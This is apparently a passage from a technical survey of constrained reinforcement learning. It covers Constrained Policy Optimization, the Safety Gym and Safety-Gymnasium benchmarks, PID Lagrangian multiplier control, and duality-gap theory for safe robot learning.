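The formulas use H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, but computing H⁻¹ directly is impractical for a large network. Judging by its layer sizes, the largest policy in the 2017 experiments had about 9,000 parameters, so H would have about 81 million entries. Schulman and colleagues had already avoided computing the inverse in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* by using the conjugate-gradient method, and Achiam and colleagues did the same.

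The method solves Hy = g for the vector y, which equals H⁻¹g. It starts from y = 0 and improves the guess in rounds. Each round moves y the best possible distance along one direction, computes the remaining error g − Hy, and sets a next direction that will not undo earlier progress. With n parameters and exact arithmetic, the method finishes in at most n rounds, but programmers usually stop it far sooner.

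Each round requires only the product of H with a vector v. Software can compute this without constructing H, by taking the gradient of the KL divergence, forming its dot product with v, and differentiating the result. Another open-source library, garage, does this with an algorithm Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994. CPO runs the method once for g and once for b. After that, q, r and s are simple dot products.

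Stopping early leaves an error in the step, and there is little evidence on how much it matters. In *Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO)*, an informal re-implementation by Safe RL Team, ten or twenty rounds sometimes left an error bound above 100 per cent, so the answer could have been no better than a guess. Rewards were still similar to those with 100 rounds, and costs were perhaps a little less steady. The team used two small control tasks, and training broke down on one for reasons they could not find.

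### When the limit cannot be met

The constraint c + b·x ≤ 0 divides the space of possible steps into a permitted side and a forbidden side, separated by a flat boundary. The shortest step to that boundary, measured by x·Hx, has size c²/s. The trust region extends to 2δ on the same measure, so the boundary passes through it when c²/s is less than 2δ. The cases below use the same g, b, H and δ as the example and change only c.

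| Current excess c | Position of the limit | Step | Predicted excess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | Every step in the trust region meets it | (0.71, 0.71) | −0.79 |
| −0.2 | It cuts the trust region | (0.20, 0.98) | 0 |
| 0.5 | It cuts the trust region | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0 |
| 1.5 | No step in the trust region meets it | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |

When c is −1.5, the limit is irrelevant and CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step. When c is −0.8, the boundary passes through the circular trust region, but the TRPO step is still the best choice because it raises cost by only 0.71, less than the 0.8 allowed.

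At c = 0.5 the policy is already over its limit, but some steps in the trust region would bring it back within the limit, so CPO needs no special procedure. The constraint forces the first parameter down by 0.5, but the trust region leaves enough room for the step to increase predicted reward slightly, by 0.37.

If c is 1.5, even the most cautious step in the trust region leaves the policy over its limit. CPO then ignores reward and reduces cost as quickly as it can:

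x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b.

In the example, this recovery step is (−1, 0). It lowers predicted reward by 1 and leaves the policy still 0.5 over its limit. If the gradients stayed the same, the next update would be the one in the third row, which reaches the limit.

Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction by shrinking the permitted part of the trust region. The best permitted step is (−0.9, 0.44) at c = 0.9 and (−0.99, 0.14) at c = 0.99. At c = 1, the only permitted step is (−1, 0). The recovery step continues in the direction the ordinary update was approaching. Agnihotri and colleagues add the reward gradient to the same formula, so that recovery still takes some account of reward.

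*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), which extends CPO to several agents, uses the same recovery step and claims that a feasible policy is easy to recover because each update is small. That is reasonable when one bad update has just pushed the policy over its limit, but a policy that starts training far above its limit may need many recovery steps and will break the limit throughout them.

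### Checking the step before taking it

The proposed step depends on a linear estimate of cost and a quadratic estimate of divergence, and both become less accurate as the step gets longer. A step that looks safe on these estimates can exceed the limit when CPO recalculates the predicted cost from the records using the new network's action probabilities. CPO therefore uses a backtracking line search, which tries the full step first and keeps shortening it until it passes this check.

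OmniSafe shortens the step by a fifth each time and makes up to 20 attempts, the last at about 1.4 per cent of the original length. If every attempt fails, the policy stays as it was. To pass, a step has to meet these conditions:

- The average KL divergence is at most δ.
- Predicted cost rises by no more than the room left under the limit, or does not rise at all if the policy is already over it.
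- Predicted reward does not fall, unless the policy is already over its limit.

The second condition is weaker than the one in Algorithm 1, which describes the line search as enforcing the limit itself. During recovery, no step in the trust region can meet the limit, so a weaker condition is necessary.

Schulman and colleagues found that, without a line search, TRPO occasionally took large steps that caused a catastrophic loss of performance. Omitting the line search seems to affect CPO less. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) compared CPO with and without it at δ = 0.01. Without the line search, rewards varied more between runs, especially on one simple task, but CPO reached policies within the limit slightly sooner. The paper attributes this to the line search usually making the steps smaller, and conjectures that the difference would disappear with a smaller δ.

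The line search checks each step against the same recorded episodes used to compute it. A step can therefore pass every check and still break the limit, either because the new policy visits different states or because the recorded episodes happened to be unusually safe.

### Cost shaping

To leave a margin for these errors, Achiam and colleagues applied the limit to a larger cost than the true one. The shaped cost is

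C⁺ = C + Δ, with Δ ≥ 0,

where C is the true cost and Δ is an extra charge for being close to danger. The shaped total can never be less than the true total, so a policy that keeps the shaped cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

In the experiments, Δ was the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, as estimated by a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The number of steps was 5 for the simplest robot and 20 for the others. Achiam and colleagues trained the network further at every update, in most cases with 25 gradient steps. If a robot approaches an unsafe area three times, with estimated probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, but never enters, its true cost is 0 and its shaped cost is 1, the sum of the three estimates.

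Cost shaping also helps with learning. If unsafe events are rare, most recorded runs have a true cost of zero and contain little information about which actions are risky. The added cost distinguishes runs that came close to an unsafe event from runs that didn't, but how well it does so depends on the predictor. Shaping adds almost no margin if the predicted probabilities are all near zero, and it makes the robot give up reward unnecessarily if they are too high. The predictor also changes during training, so the same behaviour can have a different shaped cost later.

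### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks, Circle and Gather. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running quickly around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip through its centre. For the simplest robot, the circle is 30 units across and the strip is 5 units wide. The strip has no walls, so only the cost discourages the robot from leaving it. In Gather, the task mentioned earlier, the robot collects apples among bombs and earns a reward of 10 for each apple.

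The experiments used a point mass with two controls, a four-legged "ant" with eight, and a simple humanoid with ten. The humanoid was not tested on the Gather task. Each combination of robot and task had a single cost limit and was trained several times from different random seeds.

| Task | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Steps recorded per update | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
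| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |

A limit of 10 in Ant-Circle lets the ant spend about a twentieth of its discounted time outside the strip. The limit in Point-Gather allows about one bomb every ten episodes on average. The 50,000 steps behind each update make up more than 3,000 episodes in Point-Gather but only about 50 full-length ones in Humanoid-Circle, so the estimate of the current cost is much noisier in Humanoid-Circle.

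Ordinary TRPO, which ignores costs, exceeded the limit in every task. This confirmed that the robots had to give up some reward to stay safe. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks.

Most of these curves plot the shaped cost, because CPO limited that quantity. Point-Gather is the exception, because its episodes were so short that Achiam and colleagues did not use shaping. A shaped cost at the limit implies a true cost at or below it, so the curves do not hide a safety failure on average. But they make the other methods harder to judge, because a method whose shaped cost exceeded the limit may still have kept its true cost below it.

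A separate test in Ant-Circle and Ant-Gather measured the true cost. CPO stayed almost completely within the limit with shaping and went slightly over without it. This suggests that the basic update did most to limit the cost and that shaping corrected most of the remaining error. The paper has no such test for the humanoid, whose updates used the fewest episodes.

### Comparison with primal-dual training

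For the main comparison, Achiam and colleagues gave a primal-dual method the same trust region, line search and shaped costs as CPO, so that the two differed only in how they set the constraint multiplier. The primal-dual method started its multiplier at zero. It usually ended training with a policy within the limit, but during training the cost was often too high or unnecessarily low.

The problem is clearest in Ant-Circle. The primal-dual policy roughly met its limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run. Running brought much more reward but took the ant out of the safe strip. The multiplier was still set for a slow-moving ant, so the cost spiked before the multiplier had risen enough. CPO avoided this lag by recalculating its multiplier from the latest data.

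One remedy would be to start with a high multiplier and let it fall. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting multiplier of 1,000 in the two point-mass tasks. The policies stayed within their limits, but their returns were much lower. However, the multiplier could fall only very slowly in these runs. Each update changed it by 0.01 times the excess of cost over the limit, and cost can't be negative, so with Point-Circle's limit of 5 it could fall by at most 0.05 per update. Getting from 1,000 to zero would take at least 20,000 updates in Point-Circle and a million in Point-Gather. The test therefore shows that a very large, nearly constant penalty lowers returns, but not whether a moderately high starting multiplier would have worked.

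The step size for the multiplier was also chosen by trial and error. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which did better. If the step size is too small, the multiplier changes too slowly to enforce the limit, and if it is too large, the multiplier rises too much after each violation and the policy becomes too cautious. CPO has no such setting, which is a practical advantage, but trying only two values was a narrow search for the method it was compared with.

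### Comparison with fixed penalties

Achiam and colleagues also trained TRPO on reward minus a fixed penalty times the shaped cost, with penalties of 1, 5 and 50. The formula has a plus sign in the 2017 paper, an error Achiam corrected in his thesis. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 was too weak, and the ant maximised its reward while incurring a very high cost. With a penalty of 5, it kept its cost low but never learned to earn any reward. The fast-or-slow robot's behaviour switched just as abruptly.

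A value between 1 and 5 might have given an acceptable result, but the experiment did not include one. The results still show how narrow the useful range can be, whereas CPO reached a reasonable balance using only the limit.

Achiam and colleagues released their code with a script for repeating the Point-Gather experiment. The published comparison with primal-dual training favoured CPO, but it covered five tasks and one simple rule for adjusting the multiplier. After CPO performed poorly on a larger benchmark, Achiam qualified the earlier result in his thesis, writing that "the story is complicated and merits further analysis".

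## The 2019 benchmark that contradicted the first results

In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a larger set of simulated robot tasks, and CPO exceeded its cost limit on nearly all of them. Primal-dual methods, which had done worse than CPO in 2017, mostly stayed close to the limit. Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, was also a joint first author of the Safety Gym paper. In the release post, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), he and his colleagues described the finding as "overturning a previous result in the field".

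### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point moves on a flat surface and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. In the Goal task, the robot travels to a series of marked spots. In Button, it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push, it moves a box onto a target.

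Each of the nine combinations has three levels. Level 0 has no hazards and lets programmers check that ordinary learning works. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 constrained environments and add hazards, which are denser at level 2. Depending on the task, the robot has to avoid marked circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

The software randomises the layout before every episode, so a policy can't memorise a safe route and has to respond to what the robot's sensors detect. In the 2017 Circle task, by contrast, the safe strip was always in the same place.

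An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, however many hazards it touches at once. Ray and colleagues limited the undiscounted total cost to 25 per episode on average, so a policy could be unsafe in up to 2.5 per cent of its steps. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds for each algorithm and environment.

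### Counting harm during training

The 2017 paper compared methods by the shape of their cost curves, so readers had to judge how much a brief spike mattered. Ray and colleagues added a single number, the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. If the average training episode just meets the limit, the cost rate is 25/1,000, or 0.025.

The 2019 benchmark used a cost rate instead of a total so that runs of different lengths could be compared. It counted every unsafe step, including those within the limit, because each one carries a risk of harm. The paper acknowledges that a run alternating between episodes costing 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as a run in which every episode costs 25, although the second is clearly preferable.

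Later researchers proposed measures that separate such cases. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) counts dangerous episodes, in which more than a tenth of the steps are unsafe. On two Safety Gym tasks, the comparison methods barely kept even their average share of unsafe steps within that limit. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that the cost rate ignores severity and proposes measuring the expected length of the longest run of unsafe steps. By this measure, twenty unsafe steps in a row count as worse than twenty scattered through an episode.

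### The results

The comparison covered five methods. TRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler relative that keeps updates small without computing a curvature matrix, both ignore costs. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a learned constraint multiplier to those two methods. The fifth method was CPO.

To average over environments with very different scores, Ray and colleagues divided every result by that of unconstrained PPO. Violation is the excess over the limit on the same scale:

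violation = max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_C of PPO − 25).

A policy within its limit scores 0, and one that exceeds the limit by as much as PPO scores 1. The averages over all 18 environments at the end of training were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
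| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

In an environment where PPO incurs a cost of 100 per episode, a violation of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 69, and one of 0.018 to a cost of about 26. An excess in one run counts in full, while a run well below the limit scores 0 and cannot offset it. The small violations of the Lagrangian methods therefore do not mean that they usually ended just above the limit.

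CPO's return was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, but this does not show that CPO is better, because reward and safety conflict in these environments and a method can always earn more by ignoring the limit, as TRPO did. The fast-or-slow robot would earn 7 by going fast half the time, compared with 5.2 for the best policy within its limit, but the policy that earns 7 breaks the limit and so does not solve the constrained problem. Ray and colleagues therefore ranked every agent that broke its limit below every agent that kept to it, and compared returns and cost rates only among agents that kept to it.

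The cost rates weaken the case for CPO more than the final violations do, because CPO's main claimed advantage was safety during training. In the 2017 experiments, the primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but broke it during training. In the 2019 benchmark, both Lagrangian methods had less than half of CPO's cost rate over the whole of training.

### The four-legged robot

Results differed greatly between robots, which the averages do not show. CPO's violation was 0.353 for Point and 0.361 for Car but 1.065 for Doggo, where it was slightly higher than that of PPO, which does not constrain cost. CPO's cost on Doggo was still lower than that of TRPO, the method it extends, which had a violation of 1.513.

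The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo's violation to about 0.02, but their returns were 0.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Doggo rarely touched hazards because it barely moved. The ranking rule places these policies above CPO's, even though they are useless for the task. Unconstrained methods could teach Doggo to walk, and TRPO-Lagrangian could steer Point safely with a return of 0.565, but no method tested could teach a legged robot to walk and avoid hazards at once. Since a third of the 18 environments use Doggo, part of the Lagrangian methods' good safety record comes from this inactivity.

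### Why CPO overshot its limit

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their environments were harder than those used in 2017. They did not test which approximation was at fault. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later explained more specifically that uncertainty in the environment makes the cost estimates inaccurate, so CPO misjudges which policies near the current one are feasible.

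The small amount of data behind each update makes this plausible. For Point and Car, an update used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, each with a different layout. If the cost of an episode had a standard deviation of 40, the average over 30 episodes would have a standard error of about 7, more than a quarter of the limit. The 2017 experiments had used over 3,000 episodes per update in Point-Gather.

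However, noise of this kind should put the cost below the limit about as often as above it, and CPO's average cost stayed far above the limit. A lasting excess suggests an error mostly in one direction. In 2017, for example, an overestimate of how strongly the parameters affect cost had made small corrections look sufficient.

A primal-dual method can correct such an error without identifying it. The multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is above 25, and eventually the penalty is large enough to change the policy. CPO recalculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, so it does not respond more strongly after a series of failed corrections. The multiplier's slow adjustment, which caused the cost spike in Ant-Circle, may therefore have helped in Safety Gym. This explanation would account for both sets of results, but neither paper tested it.

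Ray and colleagues tested only CPO's basic update, leaving out the failure predictor, the small network that had given CPO a safety margin in 2017. The omission probably explains only a small part of the result, because CPO without the predictor had gone only slightly over its limit in 2017, and the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym had no predictor either.

The other weakness was that the researchers tuned each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and they warned that the results did not show the best each could do. Better settings might have narrowed the gap, but with three seeds in each of 18 environments, chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.593 against 0.018.

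### The case for constraints as a standard

Ray and colleagues also proposed that researchers adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to specify safety, whichever algorithm performed best. Their argument starts from engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the conditions that lead to harm. A cost with a limit expresses this requirement directly.

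OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that is penalised for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing the right penalty, and training adjusts the penalty until the car meets that rate.

A limit also suits typical safety requirements better than a weighted sum of several goals. Most requirements have a point beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit marks that point, and learning with several weighted objectives has no standard way to mark it.

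The paper rejects two other definitions of safety. The first relies only on the return, for example by requiring it to improve steadily, vary little or stay above a minimum. This combines how well the agent does its task and how safely it does it into a single number. The second counts an agent as safe if it can undo every mistake. This is often sensible for robots, but it also forbids useful irreversible actions, such as welding two parts together.

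### Does a cost function only move the problem?

The most serious objection is that a designer can misspecify a cost function as easily as a reward function. This objection comes from research on alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends.

Safety Gym's level 1 Goal environments include a vase that the robot may knock over at no cost, so a policy can break it in every episode and still be feasible. The designers left this cost out deliberately, but if they had forgotten it, the robot would behave the same way, and neither the violation nor the cost rate would reveal the mistake.

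Ray and colleagues see constraints as compatible with alignment methods that learn an agent's objective from human judgements, because people can supply data for costs as well as rewards. They conjecture that separating costs from rewards makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks, and makes agents meet those requirements more reliably.

One reason they give is that an algorithm generally needs less data to learn when it can exploit the structure of the problem, such as the division of instructions into things to do and things not to do.

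The 2019 experiments do not test these conjectures, since every cost was written by hand and every agent stayed in one environment throughout. The paper proposes two experiments on transfer. One would keep the task and change the safety requirements, such as by moving an agent from level 1 to level 2, to measure how quickly it adapts. The other would keep the requirements and change the task, to see whether the agent forgets the requirements while learning something new.

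Their argument that a ban on striking people applies to any task is stronger for a rule than for a learned version of it, because a network that learned to recognise such contact beside one assembly line may miss it beside another. The reply answers the claim that constraints are incompatible with learning from people, but somebody must still supply the right data. Researchers have since used human labels to train cost models for language models.

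Achiam returned to the same problem in the closing chapter of his 2021 thesis, with less emphasis on algorithms. Engineers in the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries, he wrote, distinguish between losses (harm that occurs), hazards, risk (a combination of severity and frequency) and safety requirements. They analyse hazards and review safety throughout a system's life, and they treat safety as a property of the whole system because interactions between parts can create danger. In his experience, most AI safety researchers did not know these concepts. He rejected the view that the difficulty of specifying AI behaviour makes older specification methods useless for AI.

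He also acknowledged that Safety Gym can show whether a learning procedure is well designed and well implemented, but not whether a system is safe to deploy, and that its hazards are only crude versions of those in robotics. He called for "safety infrastructure", meaning standard procedures for hazard analysis, along with datasets, classifiers and tests for particular fields. Even the best constrained algorithm, he argued, will not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless somebody has first assembled correct medical data and ways to evaluate the answers. This accepts much of the alignment objection, because people, not the learning algorithm, decide what to count as a cost, and the limit is only as good as their decisions.

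The thesis also describes how CPO's poor results led Achiam to return to Lagrangian methods and add a control technique that steadies the multiplier.

### Different code, different scores

Safety Gym depended on a software package that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark on current software and added robots, camera-only tasks, tasks for several agents, and velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward for running but must stay within a speed limit. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms.

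To check their code, they ran CPO in three implementations: SafePO, OpenAI's 2019 code, and the RL-Safety-Algorithms library. Each used the usual cost limit of 25. The entries below give return relative to PPO, then cost as a multiple of the limit, for the four navigation tasks and one of the six velocity tasks.

| Environment | SafePO | OpenAI's 2019 code | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
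| Point, Goal | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.28 / 2.05 |
| Point, Button | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.03 / 3.25 |
| Car, Goal | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.46 / 1.25 |
| Car, Button | 0.08 / 1.75 | 0.34 / 3.65 | −0.06 / 3.30 |
| Humanoid, velocity | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.83 |

CPO exceeded the limit in all four navigation tasks with every implementation, so the main finding of 2019 does not depend on OpenAI's code. The size of the excess varied between implementations. In Car-Button, for example, CPO's cost was 1.75 times the limit in SafePO and more than three times the limit in the other two implementations.

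Ji and colleagues scored each implementation by dividing its average return by its average cost over ten environments. CPO scored 0.56 in SafePO, 0.27 in OpenAI's code and 0.17 in the third library. TRPO-Lagrangian varied much less, scoring 0.51, 0.40 and 0.46 respectively. The ratio is a poor measure of constrained learning because it improves when the cost falls from half the limit to a quarter, which gains nothing under the CMDP. Ji and colleagues also wrote SafePO, the best-scoring library. Even so, CPO's score varied threefold between libraries, so a paper's choice of library can decide whether its new method appears to beat CPO.

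The 2019 ranking is less clear in SafePO's full results. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the cost limit in 12 of 20 navigation tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in six. CPO stayed within the limit in all six velocity tasks. It also did better with Doggo than it had in 2019. In the Goal task, its cost was half the limit and its return was 0.30, compared with returns of 0.18 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.05 for PPO-Lagrangian.

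CPO's costs also fluctuated less during training. PPO-Lagrangian more often produced policies far above or far below the limit, which agrees with the 2017 paper. SafePO's results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the 2019 averages do. CPO often settles above its limit in navigation tasks with random layouts, but it is steadier than PPO-Lagrangian and not clearly less safe than TRPO-Lagrangian.

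### A limit of zero

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the test harder in *GUARD* by setting the limit to zero. Their benchmark has 72 test suites, with robots that include arms and a drone, and hazards that chase the robot. They built every algorithm on TRPO with the same network design and tuned only the settings specific to each method, to isolate the effect of the safety method.

No method that works through constraints or multipliers reliably achieved zero cost. As a group, the Lagrangian methods were the safest and gave up reward when necessary. CPO and a close variant kept their returns near TRPO's but were unsafe on robots with many joints. Zhao and colleagues noted that this matches the Doggo results of 2019.

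When the limit d is zero, the measured excess J_C − d in a primal-dual method can never be negative, so the multiplier grows after every violation and never shrinks. This probably contributes to the low returns. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that Lagrangian methods failed to earn a reasonable reward on Safety Gym tasks when the limit was 0 instead of the usual 25, and attributes this to unstable training. The good 2019 results for these methods therefore apply to a limit that allows some unsafe steps.

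### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Safety-Gymnasium remains a common choice. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a new constrained method, uses five of its locomotion tasks and four of its navigation tasks, and runs all algorithms in the OmniSafe library. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight tasks and five seeds, and still includes CPO as a comparison. Some researchers still use altered versions of the older environments. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) combines modified Safety Gym tasks with speed-limited running tasks. Because each paper selects its own few environments, their scores are hard to compare.

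Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, argued that robotics tasks reveal little about industries such as energy and manufacturing, where decisions often combine whole-number choices with strict structural rules. They built nine environments from operations research problems and connected them to OmniSafe. Existing algorithms handled some of these environments, but others exposed what they regard as fundamental limitations.

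*CRAX* (2026) improves speed by running more simulations in parallel than Safety-Gymnasium can on the same hardware. Its comparison trained each method for 500 million steps, fifty times as many as the 2019 benchmark used for Point and Car. It also reports how much each method violates safety constraints during training, which tables of final scores leave out. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the two simple methods that outperformed CPO in 2019, was the only method tested that met every cost limit on the two harder levels.

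## Ways of enforcing constraints since 2018

The primal-dual methods that did well on Safety Gym have a problem: cost and multiplier tend to swing up and down during training. Since 2018, researchers have mostly tried to damp these swings or to replace the multiplier with another way of keeping to the limit. The newer methods have improved the trade-off between reward and cost on some tasks, but none avoids unsafe behaviour altogether on the harder navigation tasks.

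### Why the multiplier oscillates

The fast-or-slow robot is the simplest example of the problem. Going fast has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.2. The best response switches from always going fast to always going slow when the multiplier ν rises above 6.

If each update adds 0.1 times the excess cost to ν, an always-fast policy, which is 0.8 over the limit, raises ν by 0.08, and an always-slow policy, which is 0.2 under it, lowers ν by 0.02. Once ν is close to 6, training repeats a cycle of one fast policy and four slow ones. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.2, which meets the limit, but every policy in it is poor, because the fast one has five times the permitted cost and the slow ones earn 4 when 5.2 is possible.

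A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, which turns the flips into waves. Let the probability p of going fast change at the rate η(6 − ν), where η is the policy's learning rate, and let ν change at the rate α(p − 0.2). Then p accelerates at

−ηα(p − 0.2),

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The policy passes through the correct value of 0.2 at full speed and overshoots on the other side, again and again.

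*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) builds on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who showed that Lagrangian training converges if there is enough damping, though it may oscillate on the way. In most problems, the curvature of the return and the cost provides some damping.

### PID control of the multiplier

The usual multiplier is proportional to the running total of all past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. Such a total keeps growing for as long as the cost is over the limit. It is therefore largest just when the cost has come back down, and it then pushes the cost too low. Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and set

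ν = K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − previous J_C),

where I is the running total of J_C − d and the three K's are settings that the programmer picks. Neither I nor ν may fall below zero.

The table shows an invented run with a limit of 25, K_I = 0.01 and K_P = K_D = 0.05. The cost starts at the limit, and the running total starts at 100.

| Update | Cost | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | Multiplier ν |
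|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 45 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 35 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.30 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |

The integral term peaks after the cost does and has hardly fallen by the time the cost is 10 below its limit. The proportional term follows the current excess, so the multiplier peaks with the cost. In the spring equation, this term adds the missing friction. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even below the limit, and is zero when the cost is falling, so it never slows a recovery. When the cost is steady at its limit, the proportional and derivative terms are both zero, so only the integral term can hold the multiplier at the level the problem requires, such as 6 for the robot.

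Stooke and colleagues also divided the policy's objective by 1 + ν, since a large multiplier would otherwise cause very large steps. They added the PID rule to PPO and tested it on Safety Gym. With the integral term alone, costs oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most environments. On the Button task with the four-legged Doggo, adding a proportional term damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

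They measured safety during learning by summing the excess cost over all the policies that training produced. In four environments covering all three robots, the proportional term reduced this sum for every K_I below about 0.1. A large K_I could remove the oscillations without a proportional term, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the returns fell.

These tests mostly compare the method with a version of itself that lacks the extra terms, and Doggo's limits were two to eight times the 25 used in the 2019 benchmark. Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after much tuning. In its Car-Goal test, both had a return of 2.91, with average costs of 13.7 and 16.7. In the experiments of *CSPO*, PID control had a return of 1,579 on a hopping task and PPO-Lagrangian had 607, both within the limit. On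 Point-Goal, however, PID control had a return of 6.4 and PPO-Lagrangian had 21.8. A single setting of the K's apparently does not suit every task.

### What a zero duality gap establishes

Primal-dual training relies on there being no duality gap, which for small CMDPs follows from the linear program. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this also holds for continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within every limit.

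Their proof shows that the best attainable return, plotted against the cost limit, never falls below the straight line between any two points on the curve, which a zero gap requires. For example, the best policies at limits of 0.1 and 0.3 each have an occupancy measure, the share of time spent on each state and action. The average of these two measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. Because return and cost are both linear in these shares, that policy has a cost of at most 0.2 and a return halfway between the other two. The best return at a limit of 0.2 is therefore at least that high. For the fast-or-slow robot, the curve is itself a straight line, 4 + 6d.

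The theorem allows any policy at all, and a neural network can represent only some. If the network can imitate every policy to within ε in every state, where ε is the summed difference in action probabilities, the loss is at most

(B_0 + B‖ν‖)·ε/(1 − γ).

Here B_0 and B bound the size of the reward and the costs, and ‖ν‖ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter problem. With rewards and costs of at most 1, a multiplier of 6, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 7, compared with a maximum possible discounted return of 100. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks are less flexible than the bound requires, because they usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a fixed type of distribution.

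They illustrated the theory with an agent that must cross a river by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. The duality gap vanished when an exact planner found the best policy for each penalty weight. With a single learning step per weight, the gap shrank more slowly and stopped near zero. Coarser policies, which had to treat neighbouring squares alike, left a larger gap.

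The result also assumes a single fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a counterexample that the duality gap can be larger than zero when the limit must hold for the worst of several possible environments.

### Why the final policy can still be unsafe

A zero duality gap guarantees that the right multiplier exists, but optimising with that multiplier may not produce the right policy. In the robot example, different policies scored equally well at ν = 6, so optimisation could return the wrong one.

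Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a natural example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time monitoring each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the problem, but no fixed set of rewards for the three places reliably leads to this policy. If one region has a higher reward than the other, the agent neglects the other. If both have lower rewards than the base, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If all three rewards are equal, every policy earns the same total, including those that never visit one region.

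Calvo-Fullana and colleagues have the agent keep adjusting the multipliers after training, and the policy receives their current values as an extra input. In the robot example, the cycle of one fast run and four slow ones then becomes the solution. They proved that the long-run average of each constrained quantity meets its requirement with probability one, and that the average reward differs from the optimum by at most a small amount proportional to the multipliers' step size. The agent must be able to measure its costs in operation, and it may still break the limit during any single stretch of work.

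Most convergence theorems for primal-dual methods avoid the problem in a less practical way. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that these theorems apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. Using the mixture would mean storing every policy and drawing one at random. The constraint then holds on average over the draw, but the policy drawn may violate it badly.

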